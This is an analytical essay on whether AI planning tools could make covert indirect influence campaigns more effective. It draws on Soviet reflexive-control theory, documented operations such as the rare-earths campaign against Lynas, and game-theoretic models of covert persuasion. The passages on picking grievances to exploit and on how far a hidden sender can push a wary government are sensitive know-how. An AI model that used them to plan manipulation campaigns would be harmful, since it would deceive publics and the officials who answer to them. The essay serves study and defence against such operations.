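# Could AI planning tools make indirect influence campaigns more effective?

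## What an indirect influence campaign is

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. Its message may be true or false. Governments run such operations against foreign publics and sometimes against their own. Political movements and firms that sell the service also run them. An indirect influence campaign is an influence operation that pursues the sponsor's goal through a dispute that is not openly about that goal.

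Suppose a government wants to delay a factory in a rival country. It can argue against the factory, or it can inflame a quarrel that people near the site are already having, about polluted water or the price of electricity, until local officials would rather postpone the permit than defend it. The quarrel is the surface issue, the dispute that the audience sees. The delay is the strategic aim, the decision or condition that the sponsoring state wants. Soviet theorists described this idea decades ago as "reflexive control", giving an opponent selected grounds for a decision so that the opponent freely chooses what the controller wants. AI that can model a population and plan a campaign of many steps is new, and the question is whether it makes these operations more effective.

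Something close to the factory example happened in 2022. That June, Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian mining company, announced a US$120 million Pentagon contract to support a plant in Texas for separating rare earths, which are used in electric vehicles, semiconductors and weapons. Zhang (2022), in *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*, described a network of fake accounts, linked to the Chinese Communist Party, that had been attacking the company since March. The accounts posted more often after the announcement. They posed as Americans worried about pollution and reported protests in the United States that had not happened. China produced around 60% of the world's rare earths in 2021, and Zhang thought the campaign was meant to defend that position. The operators were sometimes clumsy and replied to posts about Mark Lynas, an environmental writer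 with no connection to the company. The security firm Mandiant, which found the same network, wrote that the activity "does not appear to have been particularly effective" (quoted in Defense One's *China's Disinformation Warriors May Be Coming for Your Company*, 2022).

The campaign drew on an existing worry about pollution. Malaysian residents had raised health concerns about Lynas's refinery there in 2019, and later reviews, including one by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the company complied with the rules. The fake accounts reused a picture of the 2019 protests. The presence of foreign accounts in a dispute therefore doesn't show whether the local people in it are sincere or right. The campaign was also only partly indirect, since the posts attacked Lynas by name and left out only the contest over supply chains. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting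 AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes another partly indirect campaign, in which posts blamed US data centres for household power bills, to operators probably based in China. A campaign that never mentioned the factory at all would be much harder to recognise.

### Propaganda, lobbying and distraction

States try to sway foreign opinion in many ways that don't fit this description. Carnegie Endowment's *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* proposes judging influence efforts by the transparency of their origins, the quality of their content and what they call on people to do. Transparency separates open propaganda from covert propaganda. If a state broadcaster runs a story about American power bills under its own name, viewers can decide how much to discount it. But owning a real outlet doesn't make an effort open. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes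 a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who put pro-Russian scripts on a local FM station, presented as the work of local journalists.

Lobbying for a foreign government is legal in the United States if the lobbyist discloses it. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires an agent of a foreign government to register within ten days of agreeing to act, file updates every six months and conspicuously label material for the public. A willful violation can bring five years in prison. A registered agent could run advertisements about electricity prices for a government that wants to stop a factory, and readers could find out who was paying.

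Distraction resembles an indirect campaign more closely, because it too can hide its sponsor. King, Pan and Roberts, in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year and passes them off as the opinions of ordinary people. Most praise China or its revolutionary history, and they avoid controversial issues because the goal is to change the subject. An indirect campaign, by contrast, needs controversy to put pressure on the official.

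### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can write an article, translate it, summarise a poll, or answer a question as a retired farmer in Ohio might. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Given a goal, it chooses a step, carries it out (by searching the web or running code, for example), reads the result and chooses the next step. None of this requires special propaganda software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A system that can plan a product launch has most of the abilities needed to plan an influence campaign.

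Such systems vary widely in how much they do alone. Anthropic reported that some cyberattackers used its model Claude as a conversational assistant, while others ran groups of agents for hours or days with little supervision. People still picked most of the targets. Autonomy is a poor guide to harm, since humans directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins.

An AI planning tool is an AI system that chooses a campaign's aims, audiences, order of steps or adjustments. The degree of automation is a poor guide to whether a system meets this definition. A chatbot that advises one person on which grievance to exploit meets it, but a fully automatic content mill may not. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operator in Bangladesh ran a script that called Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts. The script ran with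 hardly any oversight, but the operator chose the strategy.

### Six links from a target to a decision

Investigators already analyze influence operations in stages. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) offers one such model, meant to help them disrupt operations sooner and share what they learn. Judging whether AI changes the outcome requires tracing a campaign further, until it reaches the official it aims to influence. An indirect campaign traced this far has six stages.

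An indirect influence campaign starts with a target model, which is any representation of how a person, group or government will react, from an analyst's notes to a simulated population. AI could help build one by processing more local news and survey data than a small staff can read, or by supplying synthetic respondents, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as particular people or groups would. One commercial platform that Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company used census and electoral data to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

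The next step is to choose a surface issue. It must be a grievance people already have, and its likely resolution must suit the sponsor. Anger about electricity prices, for example, might delay a factory, but it might instead lead to a new power station, which would help the factory. A planning tool that could forecast where each dispute leads would be more useful at this step than at any other, and a wrong forecast would waste all the later work.

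AI's contribution is clearest in producing content. A French advertising agency in Anthropic's case files used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Someone still has to get the articles to readers, usually through accounts or outlets that work together while misleading others about who runs them. Investigators call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Software can run many accounts but can't make real people follow them, and most of the French network's output drew little observable engagement.

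The fifth link is a change in opinion, or in perceived opinion. Residents may come to believe that the factory is raising their bills. Or their views may stay the same, while a councillor who reads several hundred angry comments concludes that voters have turned against the factory. AI might supply better arguments to persuade residents, or make it cheaper to produce the comments that sway the councillor. The Malaysian platform's operators were trying to change perceived opinion when they sought a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

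Last, officials have to make a decision, which also depends on their lawyers, their budgets and other people lobbying them. AI can affect this step only indirectly, by forecasting how a particular board will respond or by analyzing early results and adjusting the earlier steps.

A campaign succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is found by multiplying together each step's chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. In a hypothetical campaign where content succeeds 90% of the time and distribution 5% of the time, perfect content would raise the overall chance of success by about a ninth, while raising distribution to 10% would double it. Much of the AI use that companies have reported goes into content, which was probably never the step most likely to fail.

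### Cheaper, more sophisticated, more effective

AI may make propaganda campaigns cheaper, more sophisticated, or more effective. People who worry about AI and propaganda often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Cost is the easiest to study alone. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) models what propagandists spend on producing content at scale, how much language models could save them, and how far monitoring by AI companies might deter them. Such a model can show that an article costs less to produce, but not that anyone believes it. Anthropic made the same distinction for cyberattacks, saying that AI cuts the attacker's costs but leaves the potential payoff of each attack largely unchanged. Lower costs can still matter because they make marginal targets worth trying and let a sponsor afford more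 failures.

A campaign is more sophisticated if it has more steps, finer targeting, a better disguise or quicker adjustment. It is more effective if it moves opinions or decisions further than they would have moved anyway. The Malaysian platform had voter profiles, about a thousand fake accounts and a fake news outlet, and its makers advertised it as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no evidence that its material had reached authentic communities. Cruder work sometimes spreads further. Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network that targeted Lynas and that Mandiant calls DRAGONBRIDGE, once released a video with most of the spaces missing from its headline. Another of its videos reached 1.7 million people's feeds because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it.

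Uplift is what an operator achieves with AI beyond what the same operator would achieve without it. A skilled team that uses AI and succeeds might have succeeded anyway. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison, but investigators rarely see how the team would have done without AI.

### The Breakout Scale

Most ratings that companies and researchers give influence operations use a scale from *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020) by Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the research firm Graphika. The scale has six categories, based on how many communities and platforms an operation's content has reached and who has passed it on. The examples below come from Nimmo's later essay in a handbook for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022).

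| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Automated Twitter accounts that repost one another and that no one else reposts |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response |
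| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela began to share its posts |
| Four | Mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates and other high-profile people | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
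| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by the Indian Chronicles operation |

A long campaign's rating can change over time. Secondary Infektion stayed in Category Two for nearly its whole run and jumped to Category Five once, weeks before a general election.

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, and Nimmo deliberately chose the phrase "potential impact". Investigators need to rate an operation while it is still running, using things they can see at once, such as posts and news articles. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) counts it as a merit that analysts don't have to measure changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. An operation that nobody saw almost certainly failed to persuade anyone, but the same may be true of one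 that millions saw. Even a Category Six rating doesn't establish an effect, because in Nimmo's later version a credible risk of a real-world effect is enough.

The scale can also underrate an indirect campaign that needs to reach only a few people. Delaying a factory may require influencing only five county commissioners and the few dozen people who come to hearings, and a campaign that reached exactly those people would rate a One or a Two. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but fits badly where wide exposure isn't necessary. A real grievance can have the opposite effect and make a campaign's reach look larger than it is. Newspapers will cover rising power bills with or without foreign help, and that coverage counts as a breakout only if someone can trace it to the operation's own material.

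### What different kinds of evidence can show

Doctrine, such as the Soviet writing on reflexive control, is evidence of what planners intended and how they thought it would work, but not that it did work. Case records are firmer evidence because they can establish that an operation took place and what its accounts posted. The strategic aim usually has to be inferred, and Zhang hedged that inference with "presumably". The records also cover only the operations that somebody caught, which may well be the careless ones.

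Controlled experiments are the best evidence on persuasion because researchers can compare people who saw a message with people who did not. But the participants have agreed to read the message, so these experiments don't test whether a campaign could reach them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that AI-written content measurably shifts beliefs in experiments, but that there is little evidence of AI manipulating people at scale. The difficulty of reaching people may be part of the reason. Capability tests, in which an AI system plans or runs a campaign in a simulation, can show what is possible, but they depend on the simulated public behaving like a real one. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that tests before release do not always predict how a system behaves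 in the world.

AI companies' records provide the most direct evidence of planning, since staff can read what an operator asked for. But Anthropic says it loses sight of an operation once it goes live. No company can see work done on a rival's system or on a model the operator has downloaded, and OpenAI reports that Chinese strategy favours Chinese models run locally.

Measurements of effect would answer the question most directly, but they are the scarcest kind of evidence. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, wrote that the impact of influence operations is difficult to evaluate precisely. Indirect campaigns are even harder to evaluate, because the analyst has to know whether the county would have delayed the permit anyway, which is more likely the more genuine the grievance is. Detection studies are also limited, because researchers can test a method only on operations that someone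 has already identified. A method with a high success rate could still miss every well-hidden operation.

All of this evidence also becomes less relevant over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A failed campaign that relied on a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about what an agent could plan in late 2026, though some of the obstacles it met, especially finding a real audience, may not have changed much.

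## Reflexive control in Soviet and Russian theory

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, named reflexive control and devised its notation in the 1960s. He defined it as a process in which one enemy gives another the "reasons or bases for making decisions" (translated in Thomas, 2004, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*).

"Reflexive" here refers to reflection, not reflexes. The controller imitates the opponent's reasoning, works out what information would lead the opponent to the desired decision, and supplies it. The information doesn't have to be false. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) reports that V. N. Karankevich, a Russian military author, wrote in 2006 that partly true information would be enough under certain conditions. A campaign could therefore exploit a real grievance.

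### From a computing centre to the General Staff

Soviet ideologists dismissed cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems, as a reactionary pseudoscience until about 1956, then embraced it. According to Chotikul's 1986 study for the US military, *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, Lefebvre was at a Ministry of Defence computing centre in 1963, where other scientists were applying game theory to command decisions. They wanted a guaranteed result, the best outcome a commander could count on whatever the enemy did.

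Lefebvre proposed a system with three units: one to simulate the commander's own decisions, one to simulate the enemy's, and one to choose. Critics objected that a sound decision must not depend on what the enemy decides. Lefebvre answered that a commander could influence the enemy's decision by changing the information that reached the enemy, so that the enemy chose an option that looked optimal but favoured the commander.

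Lefebvre's paper on the logic of reflexive games came out in 1965, according to the bibliography of *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory* (2010), and his book *Conflicting Structures* followed in 1967. Chotikul writes that a KGB agent produced a classified report on the work in 1968 and that, according to Lefebvre, the whole subject then became secret. By the time Chotikul questioned him, Lefebvre lived in the United States and was eager for Americans to take the theory seriously, so his testimony about how highly the Soviet state valued it deserves some caution.

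Thomas divides the theory's development into four periods: research until the late 1970s, practical work until the early 1990s, a short psychological and teaching phase, and a "psycho-social" phase from the late 1990s. Scholars disagree about when officers took it up. Yüksel (2023), in *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, dates serious military attention to the early 1990s. But Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the General Staff discussed the theory in a book he co-wrote in 1976. Major General M. D. Ionov also wrote about it in the 1970s, though he had to call it "control of the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopedia listed "reflexive control" and the term had no official recognition. Yüksel relies mostly on later issues of one journal, *Military Thought*, which may explain the later date.

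### Pictures of pictures

Lefebvre's notation records who believes what. T stands for the situation, and each letter after it stands for a party's view of everything to its left. The last letter shows whose view the whole expression describes, so it helps to read from the right. In the table, X is a state that wants to delay a factory, and Y is the county board that will vote on the permit.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the factory example |
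|---|---|---|
| T | The situation | Residents grumble about power bills and rarely think about the factory |
| Tx | X's picture of the situation | The same, if X has done its research |
| Ty | Y's picture of the situation | Residents will accept the factory |
| Tyx | X's picture of Y's picture | The board thinks residents will accept the factory |
| Tyxy | Y's picture of X's picture of Y's picture | The board suspects that a foreign state is studying what it thinks |

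X now composes a new picture for the board to believe, in which furious residents blame the factory for their bills. This picture belongs to Tyx while it exists only in X's plan, and becomes part of Ty once the board believes it. Chotikul writes this step as a transformation from Tyx to Ty.

The board turns its picture of the situation into a decision using a goal and what Lefebvre called a doctrine, a rule for solving problems of this kind. If the members want to be re-elected and never defend a permit that half the county opposes, they will postpone the vote without being asked. But if they usually answer public anger by calling a hearing and publishing the electricity figures, the same false picture could lead them to clear the factory's name. X therefore needs to know how the board reasons as well as what it believes. Chotikul lists the picture, the goal, the doctrine and the decision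 as separate things that a controller can try to plant.

The symbols also combine like ordinary algebra. If X sees only the situation, while Y sees the situation and knows how X sees it, the whole arrangement is T + Tx + (T + Tx)y, which expands to T + Tx + Ty + Txy. The sum contains Txy but no Tyx, so Y can anticipate X but not the reverse.

Poker players regularly reason through these levels. *Multi-layer Analysis of IoT-based Systems* (2017), an engineering paper that borrows the notation, describes a player Y who cultivates an aggressive image. X forms that image of Y (Tyx) and plays differently because of it. If Y becomes aware of X's image of Y (Tyxy), Y can exploit it by bluffing or playing a hand unexpectedly quietly.

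Colonel S. Leonenko, a military theorist of the 1990s, used a numerical scale, the degree of reflex, to describe how far each side takes the other's reasoning into account. A side that ignores its opponent's behaviour has a degree of zero. A side that models its opponent, but assumes the opponent isn't modelling it back, has a degree of one. If the opponent has a degree of one and the first side allows for that, the first side has a degree of two. Leonenko expected the side with the higher degree to have the better chance of winning. Lefebvre told Chotikul that American society as a whole ranked zero and Soviet society one, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

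Chotikul also reports a finding from Soviet experiments that reflexive control can work without feedback. If this held generally, it would matter a great deal to an operator who has to wait a year for a board to vote. But without feedback, the operator could not discover that their picture of the target was wrong from the start.

### Komov's eleven methods

Lefebvre's transformations show where a controller can intervene but give little detail on how. In 1997, Colonel S. A. Komov filled this gap with a list of what he called "intellectual" methods of information warfare, which he had in mind for the battlefield. Thomas prints twelve entries, but overload appears twice. The list is easier to follow in four groups.

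Some of the methods use up the enemy's attention or resources. Distraction creates a real or imaginary threat to a vital place, such as a flank, while the enemy is still preparing. Overload sends the enemy more messages than it can sort out, many of them contradictory. Exhaustion gets the enemy to carry out useless operations, so it enters combat weaker.

Paralysis and deterrence both rely on fear. Paralysis points to a particular weak spot, while deterrence gives the impression that resistance is hopeless.

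Deception, provocation and pacification change what the enemy does with its forces. Deception draws those forces to the wrong region. Provocation gets the enemy to take an action that helps the other side. Pacification makes preparations for an attack look like routine training, so the enemy does nothing.

The remaining three are more political. Division means persuading the enemy to act against its coalition's interests. Suggestion means offering information that affects the enemy legally, morally or ideologically. Pressure means discrediting a government with its own population.

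Komov's categories overlap. For example, distraction and deception can both make a commander move troops to meet a false threat. The list can help an analyst describe an operation, but it doesn't cover how often any method works or against whom, so it wouldn't help a planner choose between methods.

### From commanders to whole societies

Pressure is the only one of Komov's methods whose definition mentions the population. An indirect campaign depends on pressure because it reaches the decision-maker through the public. Lefebvre's notation needs a third letter to describe this. If Z stands for the residents, then Tz is what the residents believe and Tzy is what the board thinks they believe. X can try to change Tz and wait for the board to notice, or it can change Tzy alone by making a few people look like many. Either way, X needs Tzyx, its own estimate of what the board thinks the residents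 believe, and each added letter gives X another chance to be wrong.

Russian writers moved in this direction gradually. In 1995, Ionov included support for internal forces that destabilise the enemy's rear among his methods of "power pressure". By 2000, Russian writers on information security were warning about disinformation that targets public opinion or decision-makers for reflexive control. They presented it as a threat to Russia, as such texts often do.

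A 2011 Defence Ministry document goes further, defining information war to include both mass psychological campaigns that destabilise a society and its government, and forcing a state into decisions that serve its opponents. Thomas regards this as a "somewhat hidden" reference to reflexive control. The passage does resemble reflexive control, but it doesn't use the term, and it lists the two aims without presenting the campaigns as the means of forcing those decisions.

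Later writers explicitly named public opinion as an object of control alongside the decision-maker, as Lopes (2021) does in *Russian reflexive control*, a Brazilian army officer's account based partly on studies in Moscow. Others kept to the narrower idea. In 2005, Raskin and Pelyak, two Russian authors whom Yüksel discusses, described reflexive control as identifying the other side's main decision-makers and feeding them information.

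A serious argument for staying narrow is that a society is a complex system, in which a tiny difference at the start can lead to enormously different results (Saíz Lasheras, 2025, *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*). A commander has a staff, a doctrine and a limited set of moves, while a few hundred thousand residents have none of these and influence each other. On this view, nobody could reliably steer a public toward one chosen decision. The objection is weaker against a modest aim such as delay, since many kinds of uproar can hold up a permit, and much stronger against a plan that needs a particular outcome after several steps.

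### Reflexive games

Novikov and Chkhartishvili (2014), two mathematicians at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, recast some of Lefebvre's ideas in game theory in *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion*. They start from the gap between reality and people's image of it. Players in their games have beliefs about the facts, about other players' beliefs, and about how other players make decisions. Some players are "phantoms", who exist only in someone else's beliefs, like the furious resident whom the board imagines. In an informational equilibrium, every player, real or phantom, chooses the best action given what that player believes.

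*Stability of information equilibrium in reflexive games* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2005) defines an equilibrium as stable when all the players observe exactly the result they expected. A false belief can therefore last if the results match what the players expected. For example, a board might wrongly believe that residents are furious about a proposed factory, so it postpones the permit and expects the county to calm down. The county was calm all along, so the board sees what it expected and keeps its false belief. If it had approved the factory and met no protest, it would have learned the truth. This gives a campaign for delay an advantage over a campaign for action, because delay prevents the test that would expose the false belief. In practice, board members also meet their neighbours, which may correct the belief sooner.

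A book by Novikov and Chkhartishvili applies such games to advertising, election campaigns, social networks and "mob control". The models describe how people would behave if they held certain beliefs, but don't cover how to instil those beliefs.

### How far a sender can move a wary government

Lefebvre's notation also gives no estimate of how far a target will move if it knows that someone is trying to persuade it. Economists have worked out a limit for this case using Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In the model, a sender chooses a rule for what the receiver will learn in each situation, and the receiver knows the rule and updates its beliefs correctly.

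Suppose a government puts the probability of strong public opposition to a project at 0.3 and will drop the project if that probability reaches 0.5. The sender wants it dropped. With no new information, the government goes ahead. If the sender always reveals the truth, the government drops the project in 30% of cases.

The sender can do better by adding some false alarms. It sends an alarm whenever opposition is strong, and also in three sevenths of the cases where opposition is weak. The probability of an alarm is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of those alarms are genuine, so on hearing one the government raises its estimate of the probability that opposition is strong to exactly 0.5 and drops the project. This doubles the sender's success rate from 0.3 to 0.6, even though the government knows the sender's strategy.

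No rule can do better than this. A government that updates correctly may be wrong in a particular case, but its estimates after hearing the signal must average to its earlier estimate of 0.3. If its new estimate is 0.5 or higher with probability q, the average is at least 0.5q. So 0.5q can't exceed 0.3, and q can't exceed 0.6.

The averaging argument doesn't limit a covert sender, because the government doesn't know there is a rule and misunderstands where its information comes from. It assumes the angry comments come from residents who complain only when they are really angry, so one wave of complaints moves its estimate from 0.3 to 1. The sender can produce that wave every time, whatever residents think, so the project is stopped with probability 1.

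Suspicion reduces the covert sender's advantage. Let s be the probability the government assigns to a covert sender controlling the signal and always sounding the alarm. Otherwise the signal is honest. After an alarm, the government's estimate of the probability of strong opposition is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7s). At s = 0.2 the estimate is about 0.68, and the covert sender still succeeds every time. At s = 0.5 it falls to about 0.46, and the government continues the project. The turning point is s = 3/7, or about 43%.

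In this example, suspicion has no effect until it passes a turning point, after which the covert sender always fails. An open sender would then do better, since it could still succeed 60% of the time. A covert sender might try to keep its credibility by faking fewer alarms, but it can't announce its restraint without revealing itself. Residents are harmed too, because a government this suspicious also ignores sincere protest. Real governments would react less abruptly, since officials differ in how suspicious they are and can commission a poll.

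Economists have studied this kind of doubt more generally. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the country's leader dictated it. When the bank is fully credible, the model is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

### Disputes over the theory

Lefebvre's definition is extremely broad. *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, by Klarić and Mandić, quotes a passage from his 1967 book in which he counts all provocation, lying and deception as the result of reflexive control. Others have stretched the definition further. Thomas writes that some Russians see the US missile-defence programme of the 1980s as reflexive control because it drew the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. In his later study, Thomas includes phishing emails sent to supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, since the recipients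 opened the attachment for their own reasons and infected their own computers.

Reflexive control has been used to describe things as different as an arms race and an email attachment, and a concept that broad can explain nearly any outcome afterwards. If the target does what the controller wanted, analysts can say the control worked, and if it doesn't, they can say the target had the higher degree of reflex. They could avoid this by writing down in advance which picture the controller is trying to plant, in whose mind, and what decision should follow by what date. Few case studies can meet that standard, because they start from the outcome. A 2018 study for Canada's defence research agency, quoted by Saíz Lasheras, warned that many activities look like reflexive control but aren't, and that observers easily overestimate its success.

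Saíz Lasheras also thinks Western writers have inflated the theory's place in Russian doctrine. They often link it to the "Gerasimov doctrine", a phrase coined by Mark Galeotti, who later admitted that no such doctrine exists. They also link it to hybrid warfare, though Russian authors on that subject don't mention it. Saíz Lasheras is not a neutral observer (the article calls Ukraine's 2014 Maidan uprising a coup), but Pynnöniemi and Jokela, two scholars on the other side of the argument, also noticed the omission. They suggested that it might itself be strategic deception. Saíz Lasheras prefers the simpler explanation that those authors weren't using the theory, and adds an argument from the Soviet period that misleading foreigners isn't worth misleading a state's own officers. The simpler explanation seems right, since the deception reading would treat an absence of evidence as evidence.

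But Russian military sources show that the theory is not a Western invention. Thomas's later study cites Russian military articles from throughout the 2000s that use the term, and *Military Thought* published formal definitions of it in 2018. Russian officers disagree about its value. V. I. Orlyansky wrote in 2008 that the effect of information on individuals or populations was "rather low" and that it was probably too early to say workable methods existed. Yüksel attributes Orlyansky's criticism to a traditionalist camp that distrusted information weapons in general and held most of the senior posts.

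This evidence shows that Russian officers know the theory and disagree about it, but not that they use it to plan operations. The dispute matters less than it might seem for judging what AI adds, because an operator can distort an official's picture of the public without knowing Lefebvre's theory.

It is unclear whether reflexive control is scientific. Chotikul anticipated the objection that nobody can reduce thought to exact quantities, and conceded that it might be correct. She argued that the theory would still be useful because it makes planners think through moves and countermoves from the enemy's side. According to Saíz Lasheras, critics inside Russia find the model too abstract for practical use and regard any model of an opponent's intentions as subjective guesswork.

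The charge of pseudoscience fits some parts of the theory better than others. The notation for nested pictures is just a way to keep track of them, and there is nothing wrong with it. Lefebvre's later claim that formulas can calculate a person's "ethical status" is much stronger and would need far more evidence. A planner most wants to know how a particular target will react to a particular picture, and someone has to find that out separately because it can't be derived from the algebra.

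Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the hardest case for the theory's admirers to explain. De Kievit matches Russian actions to Komov's methods and finds that the actions aimed at Ukraine's population failed. In 2021, Russian state media portrayed President Volodymyr Zelensky as a Nazi and an American puppet, especially to Russian speakers in the south. But when Russian troops arrived, people in Kherson and Mykolaiv resisted them, and the Ukrainian army had so many volunteers that it ran short of weapons for them. Russia had sent riot police alongside its front-line units, apparently expecting to control crowds in Kyiv after an easy victory.

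Russia's efforts to mislead Ukraine's commanders may have worked better. Russia passed off its troop build-ups as exercises and openly sailed landing ships through the English Channel toward the Black Sea, which suggested an attack in the south-east. Ukraine kept its best units near the Donbas, and the Russians outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv twelve to one. But Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years, so it had good reason to keep its best units there anyway.

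Defenders of the theory can answer that Russia failed because its picture of Ukrainians was wrong, and that Lefebvre always required an accurate one. That is fair, but if every failure can be explained this way, the theory is impossible to refute. The failure still shows how hard it is to get an accurate picture. Russia had every reason to understand Ukraine, and years to prepare, yet it badly misjudged how Ukrainians would react.

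### What a better target model would add

In Lefebvre's terms, a better model of the target brings Tyx closer to the real Ty. The model has to capture what Leonenko described as a "filter" of concepts, knowledge and experience, through which everyone interprets events and separates useful information from useless and true from false. For Leonenko, the controller's main task is to find the filter's weak link.

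The persuasion example shows roughly how much accuracy matters. Suppose an open sender thinks the government will drop the project once its estimate reaches 0.4, when the true threshold is 0.5. The sender raises alarms in 75% of cases, but each alarm lifts the government's estimate only to 0.4, so the project always survives. If the sender guesses 0.6 instead, it raises alarms in 50% of cases and succeeds each time, a success rate ten percentage points lower than with a correct guess. A sender with a poor model of its target should therefore err on the high side, and a better model would let it aim closer to the true threshold.

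A covert sender hardly needs a model of a trusting government, since the sender's alarm moves the government's estimate past any threshold. A model becomes valuable when the government is on guard, because the sender then has to know how suspicious the government is and which side of the turning point it is on.

In 1999, Captain F. Chausov, a Russian naval officer, proposed calculating a plan's risk from the gap between the result it guarantees whatever the enemy does and the result it should achieve if things go as the commander expects. Lefebvre's critics in 1963 wanted to rely only on the guaranteed result. A more accurate model of the target doesn't improve that result, but it gives a planner more reason to trust the higher one. A model whose forecasts are more detailed and confident but no more accurate would lead the planner to take bigger risks without better grounds for doing so.

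Leonenko wrote in 1995 that computers would make reflexive control harder, because a target could process data quickly enough to detect it, but that they might also make it easier, because a machine lacks human intuition. For example, a county board with good software could check whether a thousand complaints came from a thousand different residents, but it might be easier to fool if it relied on the software's summaries and never read the complaints itself.

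A simulated population would give the sponsor of an indirect campaign only part of what they need. The simulation could estimate Tz, how residents would react to a story about their power bills. But the board's decision depends on Tzy, what its members believe about those residents, and on the rule each member uses to turn that belief into a vote. Ionov thought control was much more likely to succeed if the controller already knew the enemy's original plan. Survey data won't reveal a board's plan, but the sponsor might learn it from the board's minutes or from a spy.

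## Documented campaigns that used unrelated domestic disputes

States were exploiting other countries' domestic disputes long before software could help them plan. Those campaigns are the baseline for any claim that AI planning tools make such efforts more effective, because they show how well people did without the tools.

Many well-known operations don't meet the definition of an indirect campaign because they attack their target by name or stir up trouble without aiming to influence a particular decision. Intent is the hardest part of the definition to establish. The best evidence is an internal document that states the aim. Timing is weaker but useful evidence, for example when accounts attack each new project in an industry soon after its announcement. The weakest evidence is that the sponsor stood to benefit, since almost any quarrel in a rival country benefits somebody abroad.

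| Campaign | Surface issue | Strategic aim | Route | How the sponsor is known | Effect on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet AIDS rumour, 1983–87 | Where AIDS came from | Hostility to the US and its bases abroad | Planted letter in an Indian newspaper, then Soviet and foreign press | KGB message in Bulgarian files, later Russian admission | Appeared in more than 80 countries; share of later belief unknown |
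| Internet Research Agency, 2015–17 | Race, Texas secession, pipelines | Division, and help for Donald Trump in 2016 | Fake American pages and accounts | US indictment, platform records | Small street protests |
| US military in the Philippines, 2020–21 | Safety of Chinese vaccines and aid | Less Chinese influence | Fake Filipino accounts | Reuters investigation, Pentagon's reply to Manila | Unmeasured |
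| DRAGONBRIDGE against Lynas, 2022 | Pollution from a Texas plant | China's lead in rare earths | Fake local residents | Links to an older pro-China network | Little engagement, no protests |
| Social Design Agency in Latvia, 2022 | Welfare, pay and living costs | Less support for Ukraine | Fake news sites and comments | Leaked files, FBI evidence | No sign that the refugee message caught on |
| Stars of David in Paris, 2023 | Antisemitism | Division in France; nothing narrower documented | Paid vandals, then fake accounts and the press | French intelligence, arrests | National outcry |

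### Campaigns that attacked their target by name

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in India, printed an anonymous letter claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS and was about to move its experiments to Pakistan. *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2009), by the historian Thomas Boghardt, traces how the story spread. A Soviet weekly revived it in 1985, an East German biophysicist made it sound scientific, and by 1987 it had appeared in more than 80 countries. Boghardt thought the KGB wanted, among other things, to turn host countries against American military bases by blaming the bases for local outbreaks.

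There is no doubt that the KGB sponsored the campaign. It told Bulgarian intelligence about the campaign in a September 1985 message, and Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged it in 1992. It is less certain that the campaign was indirect. The message's stated goal was to persuade people abroad that American weapons research had produced AIDS, which is an ordinary smear. Only the use of this claim against American bases resembles an indirect campaign, because it relied on a health scare instead of an argument about alliances.

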